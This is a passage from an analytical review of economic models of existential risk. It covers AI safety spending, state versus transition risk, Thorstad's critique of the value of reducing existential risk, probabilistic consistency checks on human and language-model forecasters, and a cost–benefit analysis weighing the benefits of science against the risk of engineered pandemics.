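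Jones also compares AI with Covid-19, when the United States gave up about 4% of its output to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. At the same rate, a 1% risk would justify spending about 13% of one year's output, far less than the 100% or more that the value of life implies. The comparison is imperfect, partly because Covid mostly killed older people and lockdowns did not remove the whole risk. But even the lower figure, spread over twenty years, is about 0.7% of output a year. The case for spending something on safety therefore holds under either benchmark, whereas even a small change in γ greatly alters Jones's running time for AI.

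### Time spent at a dangerous level of technology

In Jones's simplest model, society is perfectly safe once it turns AI off. Trammell and Aschenbrenner object in the December 2025 revision of *Existential Risk and Growth* that this can't be right if any dangerous technology already exists. They separate two kinds of danger. State risk is the danger per year of living at a certain level of technology, for example in a world with nuclear arsenals. Transition risk is the danger of each new step, such as an experiment that could go wrong.

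For state risk, the total danger depends on how long humanity spends at each level:

cumulative risk = sum over all levels of (hazard rate at that level × years spent there)

The chance of long-run survival is e^(−cumulative risk). Suppose humanity has to pass through two levels of technology, with hazard rates of 0.1% and 0.5% a year, before it reaches a perfectly safe one. If it spends 50 years at each dangerous level, cumulative risk is 0.05 + 0.25 = 0.30, and the chance of survival is 74%. If technology advances twice as fast, humanity spends 25 years at each, cumulative risk is 0.15, and the chance of survival is 86%.

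The faster path would look more dangerous to people living through it. Between the 26th and the 50th year, they would face a risk of 0.5% a year instead of 0.1%. They would be safer overall only because they'd leave the dangerous levels sooner.

If humanity stays forever at the level of technology with a 0.1% yearly risk, catastrophe eventually becomes certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine sending the world back to 1924. The yearly risk might be much lower than it is now, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs and other dangers of the past century again. If the world were sent back enough times, they would probably not survive.

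The argument assumes that a safe level of technology exists and that progress leads to it. If the hazard rate never fell below 0.1%, catastrophe would eventually be certain however fast technology advanced, and faster progress might only bring it forward. A temporary boom also doesn't help if technology then falls back to its old path, because it exposes people to the dangers of a higher level for a while without letting them leave any level sooner.

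### How wealth can make risk rise and then fall

The philosopher David Thorstad has complained that people who believe in a time of perils seldom defend the claim that it will end, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner offer an economic reason why it might. In their model, technology, A, grows at a constant rate and sets the most that people could consume. A planner chooses the share x that they actually consume and gives up the rest for safety, for example by banning risky products or paying for disease monitoring. The hazard rate is

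hazard rate = k × A^α × x^β

where k is a constant. In their simulation α is 1 and β is 2. If technology doubles and nothing else changes, the danger doubles. If people respond by giving up half of what they could now consume, the danger falls to half its original level, and they still consume as much as before.

When people are poor, they value extra consumption more and their future less than when they are rich, so the planner gives up no consumption for safety (x = 1) and the danger grows with technology. Once people are rich enough, the planner starts to give up consumption for safety, and eventually the hazard rate falls. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve, after Simon Kuznets, who thought inequality followed the same course as countries developed.

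The planner does not need to care much about distant generations, and in the simulation she discounts the future at 2% a year. The simulation begins in 1949. Its hazard rate is about 0.1% a year today and peaks in about 25 years at just under 0.2%. The chance of surviving indefinitely from today is about 65%, and jumping ten years ahead in technology would raise that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points.

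The 65% and the date of the peak are illustrative, because Trammell and Aschenbrenner set the numbers in the hazard equation to match a figure of 0.1% from the economist Nicholas Stern and to make the curve easy to see. They also assume that β is larger than α. If it weren't, safety spending could never keep up with technology, and humanity could avoid catastrophe only by letting consumption fall towards zero.

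The curvature parameter γ matters here as much as curvature does in Jones's model. Long-run survival is possible only if γ is above 1. At exactly 1, the hazard rate falls in proportion to 1/t, which is too slow because the yearly risks still add up without limit. The simulation uses 1.5, and the hazard rate eventually falls by 0.4% a year, halving about every 170 years. If γ were 1.1, the same equations would give a fall of about 0.1% a year, and each halving would take more than 700 years.

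### When faster experiments reverse the result

Transition risk, by contrast, comes from each new technological step. Suppose humanity will carry out ten experiments, each with a 1% chance of ending the world. It has about a 90% chance of surviving all ten, whether they take ten years or one. Stopping after five would raise that chance to about 95%. In this case only the number of experiments matters, so stopping early is safest.

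Speed matters if experiments are more dangerous when people run many at once, perhaps because nobody has time to learn from one before starting the next. To represent this, Trammell and Aschenbrenner make the hazard rate proportional to the speed of progress raised to the power ζ. Going twice as fast halves the time needed for the same progress but multiplies the yearly hazard by 2^ζ. If ζ is 1, the two effects cancel. If ζ is above 1 and policy does not respond, faster progress raises cumulative transition risk.

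A planner who responds to the danger can change that threshold. With γ at 1.5 and β at 2, once safety efforts are under way, a brief acceleration lowers transition risk as long as ζ is below 5. But the model assumes that one safety measure can cover many experiments at once. That is reasonable for testing wastewater for new viruses, which costs about the same however many laboratories are working, but not for protective equipment that every laboratory has to buy.

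Real technology brings both kinds of danger. The table uses invented numbers to show the chance of catastrophe before the world becomes safe. It assumes that the total hazard today is 1% a century, that the world becomes safe after as much progress as would take 1,000 years at today's speed, and that transition hazard rises with the square of the speed of progress.

| Speed of progress | If 80% of today's hazard is state risk | If 20% of today's hazard is state risk |
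|---|---|---|
| A quarter of today's | 28% | 10% |
| Half of today's | 16% | 8% |
| Today's | 10% | 10% |
| Twice today's | 8% | 16% |
| Four times today's | 10% | 28% |

The two worlds have the same hazard today, but the safest course is to double the speed of progress in one and halve it in the other. Stopping completely is fatal in both because some state risk always remains. Trammell and Aschenbrenner reach a similar general conclusion in their December 2025 paper. In a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), they write that if hazard rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation, the safest growth rate may be finite, but "as long as there is any state risk at all, it remains positive". They add in the abstract that this rate "may easily be high".

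A positive rate could still be far below the current rate. 2PM, a business newsletter, nevertheless told executives that slowing down "does not reduce long-term risk" and applied that claim to launching consumer brands.

Estimates of the split between state and transition risk vary widely. After Aschenbrenner posted the first version of the model in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* in 2019, a reader objected that few new dangers would appear if growth stopped. Toby Ord had estimated human-made existential risk over the next century at about 19%, and the reader guessed that a halt would reduce this to between 0.3% and 4%. A defender of the model conceded that it left out "experiments that might go wrong", but replied that most of Ord's risk comes from technologies that don't exist yet. If today's hazard is 1% a century, he thought, most of it comes from things like existing nuclear weapons,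 and stopping research might lower it only to 0.8%.

The claims have become more careful since 2019, when Aschenbrenner warned that even short-term stagnation could substantially curtail humanity's future. *The Risks of Stagnation (Article for Works in Progress)* sums up his view: "it is stagnation that is risky and it is growth that leads to safety". In his first model, researchers chose between ordinary inventions and safety inventions, and catastrophe could be unavoidable if danger grew quickly enough with the size of the economy. The 2024 version has a simpler economy and a section on transition risk that describes the effect of acceleration as ambiguous.

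### How much depends on the hazard equation

Equally reasonable equations can reverse many of these conclusions. The model holds the exponents α and β constant, but they may change over time. If safety tools are weak now but become powerful later, someone who estimates β from today's evidence could wrongly conclude that catastrophe is inevitable. People might also shift their spending towards safer goods, so that the economy grows without becoming more dangerous. The actual hazard may depend mainly on which technologies arrive first and how stable governments are, and the equation includes neither factor.

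In some scenarios in *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) assume that the hazard rate rises with the logarithm of consumption rather than in proportion to consumption. Suppose that the hazard is 0.1% a year today and doubles to 0.2% when consumption doubles. After six doublings of consumption, it will be 6.4% if it is proportional to consumption, but only 0.7% if each doubling adds 0.1 percentage points, as in the logarithmic form. The chance of surviving a century is about even at 0.7% a year and less than 1 in 700 at 6.4%. Growiec and Prettner also consider futures in which AI gradually pushes people out of power without killing them. Their scenarios lead to very different outcomes, but Growiec and Prettner conclude that even a low probability of catastrophe justifies substantial spending on AI safety.

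Another doubtful assumption is that a single planner chooses safety policy for the whole world. Such a planner would have no reason to own nuclear weapons. Countries build them because they fear one another, and may keep building them however rich they become. The same could happen with AI if companies or governments race to avoid falling behind.

A defender can answer that impatience is the bigger problem. The United States might pay about ten times as much to prevent a global catastrophe if it cared about foreigners as much as its own citizens, but many orders of magnitude more if it cared equally about all future generations. The planner in the model is already impatient, and she still makes the world safe. This answer is fair if the danger comes from carelessness or short-sighted regulation, but weaker if it comes from conflict, because people who care about the distant future may fight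 harder to control it. When only the United States had nuclear weapons, some scientists argued for a preventive war, partly because they feared permanent totalitarian rule.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy can reverse their result. In one of their examples, safety improves on a fixed timetable, however fast technology advances. Suppose the hazard rate equals the level of technology divided by (1 + t)². If technology grows as (1 + t)^0.5, cumulative risk is 2 and the chance of survival is about 14%. If it grows as (1 + t)^1.5, cumulative risk is infinite and the chance of survival is zero. Actual policy is probably not close to optimal. Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost–benefit analysis, with no special weight on the far future, already justifies governments spending much more on preventing catastrophes.

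A few results hold under most of these changes. Richer people have reason to spend a larger share of their income on staying alive. A society that adjusts its safety spending as it grows can do much better than one that never does. In the simulation, keeping x at 1 forever would make catastrophe certain. A simple economic model can also produce a time of perils without many special assumptions about future inventions.

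A more conditional result applies if growth will continue whatever anyone does and either always raises the hazard rate or always lowers it. In that case, speeding up growth can't deprive humanity of a long future, because catastrophe will come anyway if growth always raises the hazard. But this reasoning doesn't support accelerating growth if growth's effect on the hazard rate changes over time, as it does on a Kuznets curve.

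### Using a delay for safety research

Trammell and Aschenbrenner mostly consider speeding up all technology together, but they agree that speeding up vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering viruses could do more good. People who want to slow AI usually have a similarly selective approach in mind, because they hope safety research will catch up during the delay.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) applies the distinction between state risk and transition risk to an AI company that divides its computing power between customers, research on stronger models and safety research. Slowing down adds months of state risk and leaves transition risk unchanged, so delay alone increases total risk. Delay can still reduce total risk if the company uses the time to learn how to make every later model safer.

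Gan asks whether a regulator could promise both a cap on monthly risk and a delay of no more than a year. In his main scenario, the final model would be about 57 times more dangerous than the cap allows, so safety research has to halve the danger almost six times. Each halving takes 2.9 months even if the company devotes all its computing power to safety, so all the halvings together take about 17 months. Development at full speed takes 18 months, so a year's delay gives the company 30 months in total.

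A company can keep both promises only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as the scenario assumes. Gan finds that it could do so by working only on safety at first and then developing its models at the normal pace. At the lowest productivity for which this plan works, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed in the main scenario. Both the 75% and the assumed productivity are judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Nobody has measured the true productivity, and if it were half the assumed value, no plan could keep both promises.

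## Using a model to check whether judgements are consistent

Even a model built on guesses, such as Jones's 1% yearly risk, can show whether a person's judgements fit together.

A set of judgements is coherent if its members don't contradict one another. For probabilities, this means that none can be below zero, those of all the possible outcomes must add up to 100%, and if two events can't both happen, the chance of one or the other must be the sum of their separate chances. Valuations can conflict too. Someone who would rather fund malaria nets than asteroid research, asteroid research than flood defences, and flood defences than malaria nets has no best choice, because whichever she picks, she would rather fund one of the others.

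### Why incoherence is a fault whatever the facts

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a forecaster who puts the Democrats' and the Republicans' chances of winning a US presidential election at 60% each. If he is willing to bet at his own odds, he will pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the Democrats win and 60 cents for one that pays $1 if the Republicans win. The seller collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1, so the forecaster loses at least 20 cents whoever wins. Philosophers call a set of bets with a guaranteed loss a Dutch book.

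He could avoid the loss by refusing to bet, but his forecasts would still be less accurate than they need to be. If either party wins, the Brier scores of his two forecasts add up to 0.52. If he had said 50% for each, they would add up to 0.50. If a third candidate wins, the total is 0.72 for his forecasts and 0.50 for the coherent pair. The coherent pair is better in every case, and we can work this out without knowing anything about the election.

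The improvement is small, though. Someone who said 90% and 10% and picked the right winner would score 0.02.

### From stated judgements to a revision

A consistency check has four steps. Suppose someone is thinking about engineered viruses.

1. She states her judgements. She sees a 30% chance of an attack this century, a 10% chance that such an attack would kill everyone, and a 0.5% chance that humanity will die out this way.
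2. She writes down how they are related: the chance of extinction from an attack equals the chance of an attack times the chance of extinction if one happens.
3. She solves for what some of her judgements require of the others. The first two imply a 3% chance of extinction, six times her own figure. To keep the 0.5%, she would have to lower the chance of an attack to 5%, or the chance that it kills everyone to about 1.7%.
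4. She decides which judgement to revise.

The model doesn't help with the last step, choosing which number to revise. She might have studied past attempts at bioterrorism and feel fairly sure of the 30%, or she might realise that she said 0.5% only because it sounded small. Some researchers use a mechanical rule that changes all the numbers as little as possible, but it adjusts a careful estimate as readily as a guess. Her judgements would be just as coherent if she chose the revision that supported the policy she already favoured.

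### High risk and astronomical stakes

Many people who worry about existential risk believe that it is high this century and that reducing it even slightly is astronomically valuable, far more so than fighting poverty or disease. Toby Ord puts the risk by 2100 at one in six, and the median estimate at a 2008 conference in Oxford was a 19% chance of human extinction. Thorstad (2023) argues in *High risk, low reward* that the first belief undermines the second, though the two seem to support each other.

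He starts from a simple model of Ord's. Let v be the value of each century that humanity survives and r the risk of extinction per century, and suppose that neither ever changes. The chance of surviving n centuries is (1 − r)^n, so the expected value of the future is

v × [(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …] = v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20% a century, the future is worth only four centuries. At 0.1% it is worth 999.

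Now suppose that somebody can cut this century's risk by a fraction f but can't affect later risks. The chance of surviving the century rises by f × r. If humanity does survive, it gets the value of this century plus the expected value of all later ones, which comes to v/r. The cut is therefore worth

f × r × v/r = fv

The level of risk cancels out, as the figures for a 10% cut show.

| Risk per century | Rise in the chance of surviving this century | Expected value if humanity survives it | Value of the cut |
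|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 percentage points | 5v | 0.1v |
| 2% | 0.2 percentage points | 50v | 0.1v |
| 0.2% | 0.02 percentage points | 500v | 0.1v |

A tenth of a century's value is large but not astronomical. Raising the chance of survival by two percentage points would save, on average, more than 160 million of the people alive today. But much smaller reductions in risk may be worth less than ordinary charity. Thorstad suggests that cutting the risk by one part in a trillion might do less good than lifting several people out of poverty.

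He tries two changes that might restore the high value. The first is to compare cuts of the same absolute size, but this weakens the case for someone who thinks risk is high. Taking 0.1 percentage points off this century's risk is worth 0.5v if the risk is 0.2%, but only 0.005v if it is 20%. The second is to let today's action reduce risk in every future century. If the risk is 20% per century, permanently cutting it by a tenth is worth about 0.56v, and even cutting it by nine-tenths is worth only 45v.

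So a person can't believe all three of these things: that risk is about 20% a century, that modest cuts are astronomically valuable, and that risk and the value of a century will stay as they are. If she wants to keep the first two, the obvious assumption to drop is constant risk, by supposing that humanity is in a time of perils. Let the risk be r for N centuries and then fall to s for good. The value of the cut becomes

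fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + f × r × (1 − r)^(N−1) × v(1 − s)/s

The second term is the extra chance of reaching the safe period times the value of the centuries in it. With r at 20% and f at 10%, the results are:

| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 27v | 3v |

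Anyone can use the model to work backwards from their own beliefs. If they think the cut in risk is worth 1,000 centuries and the danger will last two centuries, they must expect the later risk to be about 0.0016% a century, or roughly 1/12,500 of today's.

### Replies to Thorstad

Future centuries may be worth more than this one, because more people may live in them and live better. Thorstad tests several rates of growth. If value rises linearly, so that the tenth century is worth ten times the first, the 10% cut is worth 0.5v at a risk of 20% a century. If value rises with the square of time, the cut is worth 4.5v, and with the cube, 60.5v. A civilisation that spread through space in every direction at a steady speed might achieve cubic growth, but it would have to start soon. Growth raises the value of the cut far more for people who think that risk is low. At a risk of 0.2% a century,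 the cut is worth 50v with linear growth, about 50,000v with quadratic growth and 75 million v with cubic growth.

Steady percentage growth is a bigger problem for Thorstad's argument. At a risk of 20% a century, the value of the future becomes infinite once value grows by 25% a century, which is only about 0.2% a year. Thorstad thinks endless exponential growth is implausible. Income growing at 2.1% a year would exceed 10^100 dollars per person within 110 centuries, and someone a million times richer than him is not a million times better off.

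These are good objections to endless growth, but the 10% cut could be worth a lot without it. If value rose by 1% a year for a thousand years and then levelled off, the cut would be worth roughly 260v. Each century after that would hold about 21,000 times as much value as this one, which would require an enormous population or lives much better than ours.

Other replies give reasons to expect the risk to fall. Carl Sagan and Ord hoped that humanity would become wise enough to handle its own power. Thorstad considers how much particular virtues could help. He estimates that a government serving 5% of the world's people would have at most twenty times as much reason to reduce the risk if it began to act for everyone, because it would then serve twenty times as many people. The gain would be smaller for India and China, which each have more than 15% of the world's people. Settling other planets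 would protect humanity from asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts the total natural risk at about one in 10,000 this century. Thorstad thinks the economic argument that risk will rise and then fall is among the best, but he doubts that governments will spend as sensibly as it assumes.

He leaves out AI, except in a footnote, where he says the question is too large for the paper. Readers complained about this in the comments on Harris (2023), *Summary*, an online précis of his argument. Larks said that AI is the main reason most people expect the dangerous period to end. Jeremy Gillen thought that AI with the right goals should permanently reduce the other risks. In reply, titotal said that if AI permanently halved a 20% risk, the value of the future would rise only from 4v to 9v. That is correct, but Wei Dai then asked what could keep the risk as high as 10% a century. He argued that an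 advanced civilisation could build defences against every known danger and would have few new inventions left to surprise it. A permanent 10% risk would then require a threat with no affordable defence, and he guessed there was a 20% chance that one exists.

Even a small chance that risk will fall can greatly raise the value of reducing it now. Suppose someone thinks risk is 20% this century, with a 10% chance that it then drops to 0.01% for good and a 90% chance that it stays at 20%. The 10% cut is then worth about 20v, or 200 times its value in the constant-risk model, and nearly all of that comes from the possibility she thinks unlikely. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad's work, similarly argues that someone who finds a high and a low estimate of a constant risk equally credible should value the future much as if the low one were right.

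But if she gives the steep fall only a 0.1% chance, the cut is worth 0.3v. The original conflict has become a disagreement about the probability of a large and lasting fall in risk, which the model contains no evidence about.

### Reading beliefs off a model

A consistency check can also show that two estimates accepted by the same person conflict. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) examines a 2017 calculation by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie of the cost of saving a year of life by preventing biological catastrophes. They assumed that ten billion people would otherwise live on Earth for a million years, and one of their models gave a cost of $18 to $50. But other risks could end humanity sooner. When Thorstad includes a total risk of 20% a century, the cost rises to between $7,100 and $20,000, far above his benchmark of roughly $100 for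 the best health charities. With a total risk of 1% a century, the cost hardly changes. If risk is constant, the low cost and the 20% risk therefore can't both be right.

Using a model to work out what somebody else must believe is riskier. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in 2013 that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least a hundred million lives, since the Earth could support 10^16 more lives over the next billion years. Thorstad points out that if the risk is constant, it must be no more than about two in a million per century for humanity to have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting that long. That is around 100,000 times lower than many estimates for this century, so the reduction is much larger than it sounds.

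But Bostrom could reject the assumption of constant risk. Someone may think the next few centuries are very dangerous, with a small chance of permanent safety afterwards. They would then give humanity some chance of lasting a billion years without believing that the risk in any century is two in a million. The supposed hidden belief comes partly from an assumption the modeller added.

Passing a consistency check shows only that a set of judgements could be true together, and they can still all be false. For example, someone who is certain that Buzz Aldrin was the first person on the Moon and that Neil Armstrong was not has consistent beliefs, but both are false.

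### Splitting an event into steps

Many estimates of risk multiply the probabilities of a series of steps, and the answer can be badly biased even when the judgements are consistent. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, calls this mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. Suppose an engineered pandemic requires a group to want one, acquire the skill, make the virus, avoid detection and defeat containment. An analyst who gives each step a 50% chance gets an overall probability of about 3%.

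Every figure after the first should be the chance of that step if all the earlier ones have happened. A group that has already made the virus is probably skilled, careful and well funded, so it is more likely to avoid detection than most plotters. If the right figures are 50%, 70%, 80%, 80% and 90%, the total is about 20%. People may also be reluctant to put any step close to 100%, which makes the total shrink each time they divide the event into more steps. The series may also leave out other routes to the same result, such as an accident at a laboratory.

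Both sets of figures are coherent, so checking the arithmetic won't reveal the problem. The analyst can look for it by estimating the whole event directly, or by estimating two steps as one, and comparing the results. A low total can still be correct, because five things all happening may well be very unlikely. A critic who suspects the fallacy should be able to say which probability is too low.

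### Whether coherent people are more accurate

A consistency check would be more valuable if coherent people also tended to be right. Studies by Wright and co-authors in the 1980s and 1990s found no consistent link. In *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, Collins, Mandel and colleagues think that those studies were too small to detect one, and that their measures of coherence and accuracy did not match. Errors in opposite directions cancelled out in the coherence score but not in the accuracy score.

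In *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* (2013), Karvetski and co-authors used incoherence to decide how much weight to give each person in a group. In their general-knowledge experiments, 58 psychology students judged four related statements on each of 60 topics. For example, they gave the probability that the first person on the Moon was Armstrong, that it was not Armstrong, that it was Aldrin, and that it was either Armstrong or Aldrin.

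Suppose a student says 70% for Armstrong, 40% for Aldrin and 80% for either. The first two should add up to the third, but their sum exceeds it by 30 points. The smallest adjustment that makes them fit moves each answer by 10 points, to 60%, 30% and 90%. The size of this adjustment measures the student's incoherence, and students who needed smaller adjustments got more weight in the group's average. Across two studies, adjusting and weighting the answers improved accuracy by up to 30% over a simple average.

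Collins and colleagues reanalysed the students' answers. They made everyone's answers coherent before averaging, so any further gain had to come from the weights. With the best of the many settings they tried, weighting reduced the average error by 21.4%. In a second set of experiments, with 2,858 people, it reduced the error by up to 38%. That result is less surprising, because the participants worked out probabilities from figures they were given, and the correct answers followed from the rules of probability.

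The weights worked better when the students answered questions on all the other topics between related statements. Someone who knows that Armstrong was first will give matching answers without trying, but someone who is guessing will probably have forgotten her earlier guess. If the statements appear together, anyone who understands the rules can make her guesses add up. A risk modeller puts related judgements side by side and revises them until they fit, so the coherence of the finished model is very weak evidence that she knows the subject.

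Four other participants, in the second set of experiments, were coherent by accident. They answered 50% to everything, which broke no rules, so they were given a large weight. A student's coherence on other topics was also a poor guide to her accuracy on the topic in question.

More recent work has linked coherence to accuracy across forecasters in general. Ho, Budescu and Himmelstein (2025), in *Measuring probabilistic coherence to identify superforecasters*, wrote a questionnaire that tests how well people apply the rules of probability. In three forecasting tournaments, people with higher scores were more accurate, and the scores predicted accuracy better than any personal trait the team measured. *How generalizable is good judgment?* (2017) tested the coherence of superforecasters, people with excellent records on short-term questions. They did as well as or better than less accurate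 forecasters and students.

Paleka and colleagues ran similar tests on language models. They used 242 questions from forecasting websites and 1,000 generated from news articles, all about events after the models' training data ended. From these they built groups of logically related questions and asked the models each question separately. They measured inconsistency by the profit a trader could be sure of making against the answers, then compared it with the models' Brier scores. Higher is worse on both measures, so a correlation near 1 means the more consistent forecasters were also more accurate.

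| Check | Rule | Correlation, website questions | Correlation, news questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | Same question, same answer | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Either/or | P(A or B) is at least the larger of P(A) and P(B), and at most their sum | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten checks | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

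The conditional check, which uses the same rule as the example of the 30% chance of an attack, did best. But the team tested only a few models, all from 2024 and much weaker than today's, and left out any that did worse than random guessing. Some of the correlation exists because better models are better at both tasks. The models' error rates on a general knowledge test also correlated with their Brier scores, at 0.55 for the website questions and 0.38 for the news questions.

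The team then tried to make GPT-4o mini's forecasts more accurate by making them more consistent. For each question, their program asked the model related questions and adjusted the answers until they fitted together better. The adjusted forecasts were more consistent on the rules the program enforced, but they were not reliably more consistent on other rules, or reliably more accurate. This experiment is more relevant than the correlations to someone who uses a risk model to make her own judgements consistent, because it tests what happens when a forecaster removes contradictions without learning anything new about the world.

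Every question the team could score had an answer within months. The team also published 3,000 consistency checks on questions that will not have answers until 2028. These will give a first indication of whether consistency is linked to accuracy over a few years.

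## A worked case: the benefits of science against the risk of engineered pandemics

Clancy weighed the benefits of science against the chance that it will soon let small groups engineer deadly viruses. He worked out how large that danger would have to be to cancel the benefits, then compared the answer with forecasts of the danger.

He measures the effect of science by imagining that the whole world pauses it for a year. He told 80,000 Hours that the idea came from the economists Ben Jones and Larry Summers, who had asked what society would lose if it stopped all research and development for a year. In the model, a pause makes people slightly poorer and less healthy several decades later, because new technologies reach them late. The time of perils, when small groups become able to make and release such viruses, also starts a year later. If a pause would do more harm than good, then the benefits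 of an extra year's worth of science outweigh its harms, and a philanthropist has a reason to fund it.

### One family's break-even point

Suppose the time of perils begins on the day a woman's child is born. From then on, each year everyone has an extra probability d of dying in an engineered pandemic. She can't prevent this, but she can delay it by a year by pausing science. Clancy asks whether she should, given that she cares equally about her child and her future grandchild.

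Let U be the welfare of a whole lifetime. Without the pause, the child faces one more dangerous year. A child who dies in that year will never have children, so the expected loss is 2dU. The benefits of science take so long to arrive that only the grandchild gets them. They raise the grandchild's lifetime welfare by a fraction x through higher income and a fraction y through better health. The loss and the gain are equal when

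2dU = (x + y)U

which means that the break-even value of d is (x + y)/2.

To find x, Clancy scores a year of healthy life at today's average income as 2, and adds the natural logarithm of the factor by which income rises. A year of science raises later incomes by 0.25%. This adds about 0.0025 to a score of 2, so x is 0.125%.

To find y, he starts from world life expectancy, which was 72.8 years in 2019 and had been rising by about 0.338 years a year. He attributes 56% of that rise, or 0.19 years, to science, which makes a life about 0.261% longer.

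The break-even value is therefore (0.125% + 0.261%)/2, or about 0.2% a year. If the time of perils adds less than that to each person's yearly risk of death, the woman should let science continue.

Some of these inputs are judgements. US income per person grows by about 2% a year, and Clancy attributes half of that to technology. To estimate how much a pause would slow technology, he looked at patents. About a quarter of them cite scientific papers directly, and he reckons that these inventions provide 30% of the value of new technology. He assumed, "a bit arbitrarily", that a pause would halve progress on them. He also assumed that progress on another 50% of the value, which relies on science indirectly, would slow by a fifth. Together these would reduce technological growth by a quarter (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2), and a quarter of 1% is the 0.25%.

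He doubts that x or y is wrong by more than a factor of two, so the break-even value should lie between 0.1% and 0.4%. Other reasonable choices also leave it in that range. In his work on AI, Jones valued a year of life in the United States at about six times a year's consumption, while Clancy's score implies two times. With Jones's value, x falls to about 0.04% and the break-even value to 0.15%. If the woman also cares about a great-grandchild, three lives are at risk and two benefit, and the break-even value rises to 0.26%.

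### The forecasting tournament

Clancy took his estimates of the danger from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran online from June to October 2022. About 170 people took part. Half were superforecasters and half were experts on subjects such as biosecurity, AI and nuclear weapons. They answered 59 questions in four stages:

1. Everyone made forecasts alone.
2. Superforecasters discussed the questions with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts. Each person could then revise.
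3. The organisers merged the groups, so that superforecasters and experts debated each other and revised again.
4. Participants read the forecasts and arguments of other groups and made their final revisions.

The organisers promised prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030 (a later section covers the results). Nobody can yet check a forecast for 2100, so the organisers also rewarded people for writing persuasive arguments and for predicting what other participants would say.

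The main questions on pandemics asked for the probability that a disease would kill more than 1% of humanity within five years. These were the median answers at the end:

| Cause | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pathogen | Superforecasters | 0.25% | 1.5% | 4% |
| Engineered pathogen | Experts | 1.22% | 8% | 10.25% |
| Other pathogen | Superforecasters | 0.5% | 1.69% | 3.62% |
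| Other pathogen | Experts | 1% | 5% | 8.14% |

When Clancy converted these to yearly rates, the superforecasters' rate for engineered pandemics rose from 0.04% in the years before 2030 to 0.06% for 2030–2050, and the experts' rate rose from 0.18% to 0.35%. That fits the idea of a time of perils, but he calls it weak evidence because most of the changes are small compared with the spread of opinion.

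The groups still disagreed after months of debate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants. There were only 14 biosecurity experts, and they may not be typical of their field. A commenter on the announcement pointed out that 51% of all the experts dropped out of the tournament, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

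### From forecasts to a yearly risk of death

The tournament asked how likely pandemics were by certain dates, but the model needs the extra chance that a person dies in a given year. Clancy had to add several assumptions to get from one to the other:

- The current epistemic regime, in which past trends remain a usable guide, ends only if humanity dies out from some other cause or if world output grows by more than 15% in a single year. From answers to other questions, he inferred that superforecasters saw a 0.05% yearly chance of this and experts a 0.46% chance.
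- No engineered pandemic happens after the regime ends. A forecast for 2100 therefore understates the danger in a world that stays like ours, and he raised the experts' 10.25% to 14.62% to correct for this.
- The yearly chance of an engineered pandemic jumps once, around 2037 or 2038, and then stays at the higher level.
- Pandemics that kill between 1% and 10% of humanity kill 2% on average. Larger ones that leave survivors kill 20% on average.
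- Nobody can make a virus capable of causing extinction until the jump. After that, the yearly chance of extinction is constant.

On these assumptions, the superforecasters' answers imply that the time of perils adds 0.0021% a year to each person's risk of dying, and the experts' answers imply 0.0385%. The Economist estimated that Covid-19 caused about 10 million excess deaths in 2021, or roughly 0.1% of humanity. The superforecasters' figure equals one extra pandemic of that size every 48 years, and the experts' figure one about every two and a half years.

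Most of the assumptions could be quite wrong without changing how the estimates compare with the break-even value. The size of the jump depends on its date, but any date from 2030 to about 2040 gives a pandemic rate within 25% of the one he chose. The average death tolls are guesses. If both were 2.5 times as high, the superforecasters' figure would rise to about 0.005% and the experts' to about 0.06%, both still well under 0.2%.

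The experts' answer on extinction matters much more, accounting for 0.0228 of their 0.0385 percentage points, or 59%. Clancy told 80,000 Hours that participants got the question about extinction from engineered pathogens only at the end of the tournament, so they had not debated it as thoroughly as the question about pandemics that kill 1%.

Clancy also used the forecasters' own exit rates to interpret their answers, but put his own rate of 2% into the main model. This is legitimate, because he wanted to combine their view of how dangerous the current regime was with his own view of how long it would last. But a reader who accepts the result is accepting two sets of beliefs that perhaps nobody in the tournament held together.

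### Two fuller models

The example of the parent leaves out most of the world and treats all years alike. Clancy's fuller models add up the welfare of everyone alive in each future year, with and without the pause. In these models, the time of perils begins in 15 years and the benefits of science arrive after 74 years.

The first model assumes that population grows by 0.6% a year. A pause permanently lowers that rate to 0.5967%, because deaths decline a little more slowly, and the difference compounds for centuries. The second model assumes 130 million births every year, whatever happens to science. Health gains get smaller over time, nobody lives past 120, and the population levels off at around 13 billion. Any health loss in the second model comes only from people dying earlier, while in the first it also comes from people never being born.

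Clancy expresses the results as how much good an average dollar of science spending does compared with giving that dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year. A return of 70 means the science spending does 70 times as much good.

| Extra yearly mortality | Return with constant population growth | Return with realistic health |
|---|---|---|
| None | 331 | 69 |
| 0.0021% (superforecasters) | 326 | 68 |
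| 0.0385% (experts) | 239 | 48 |
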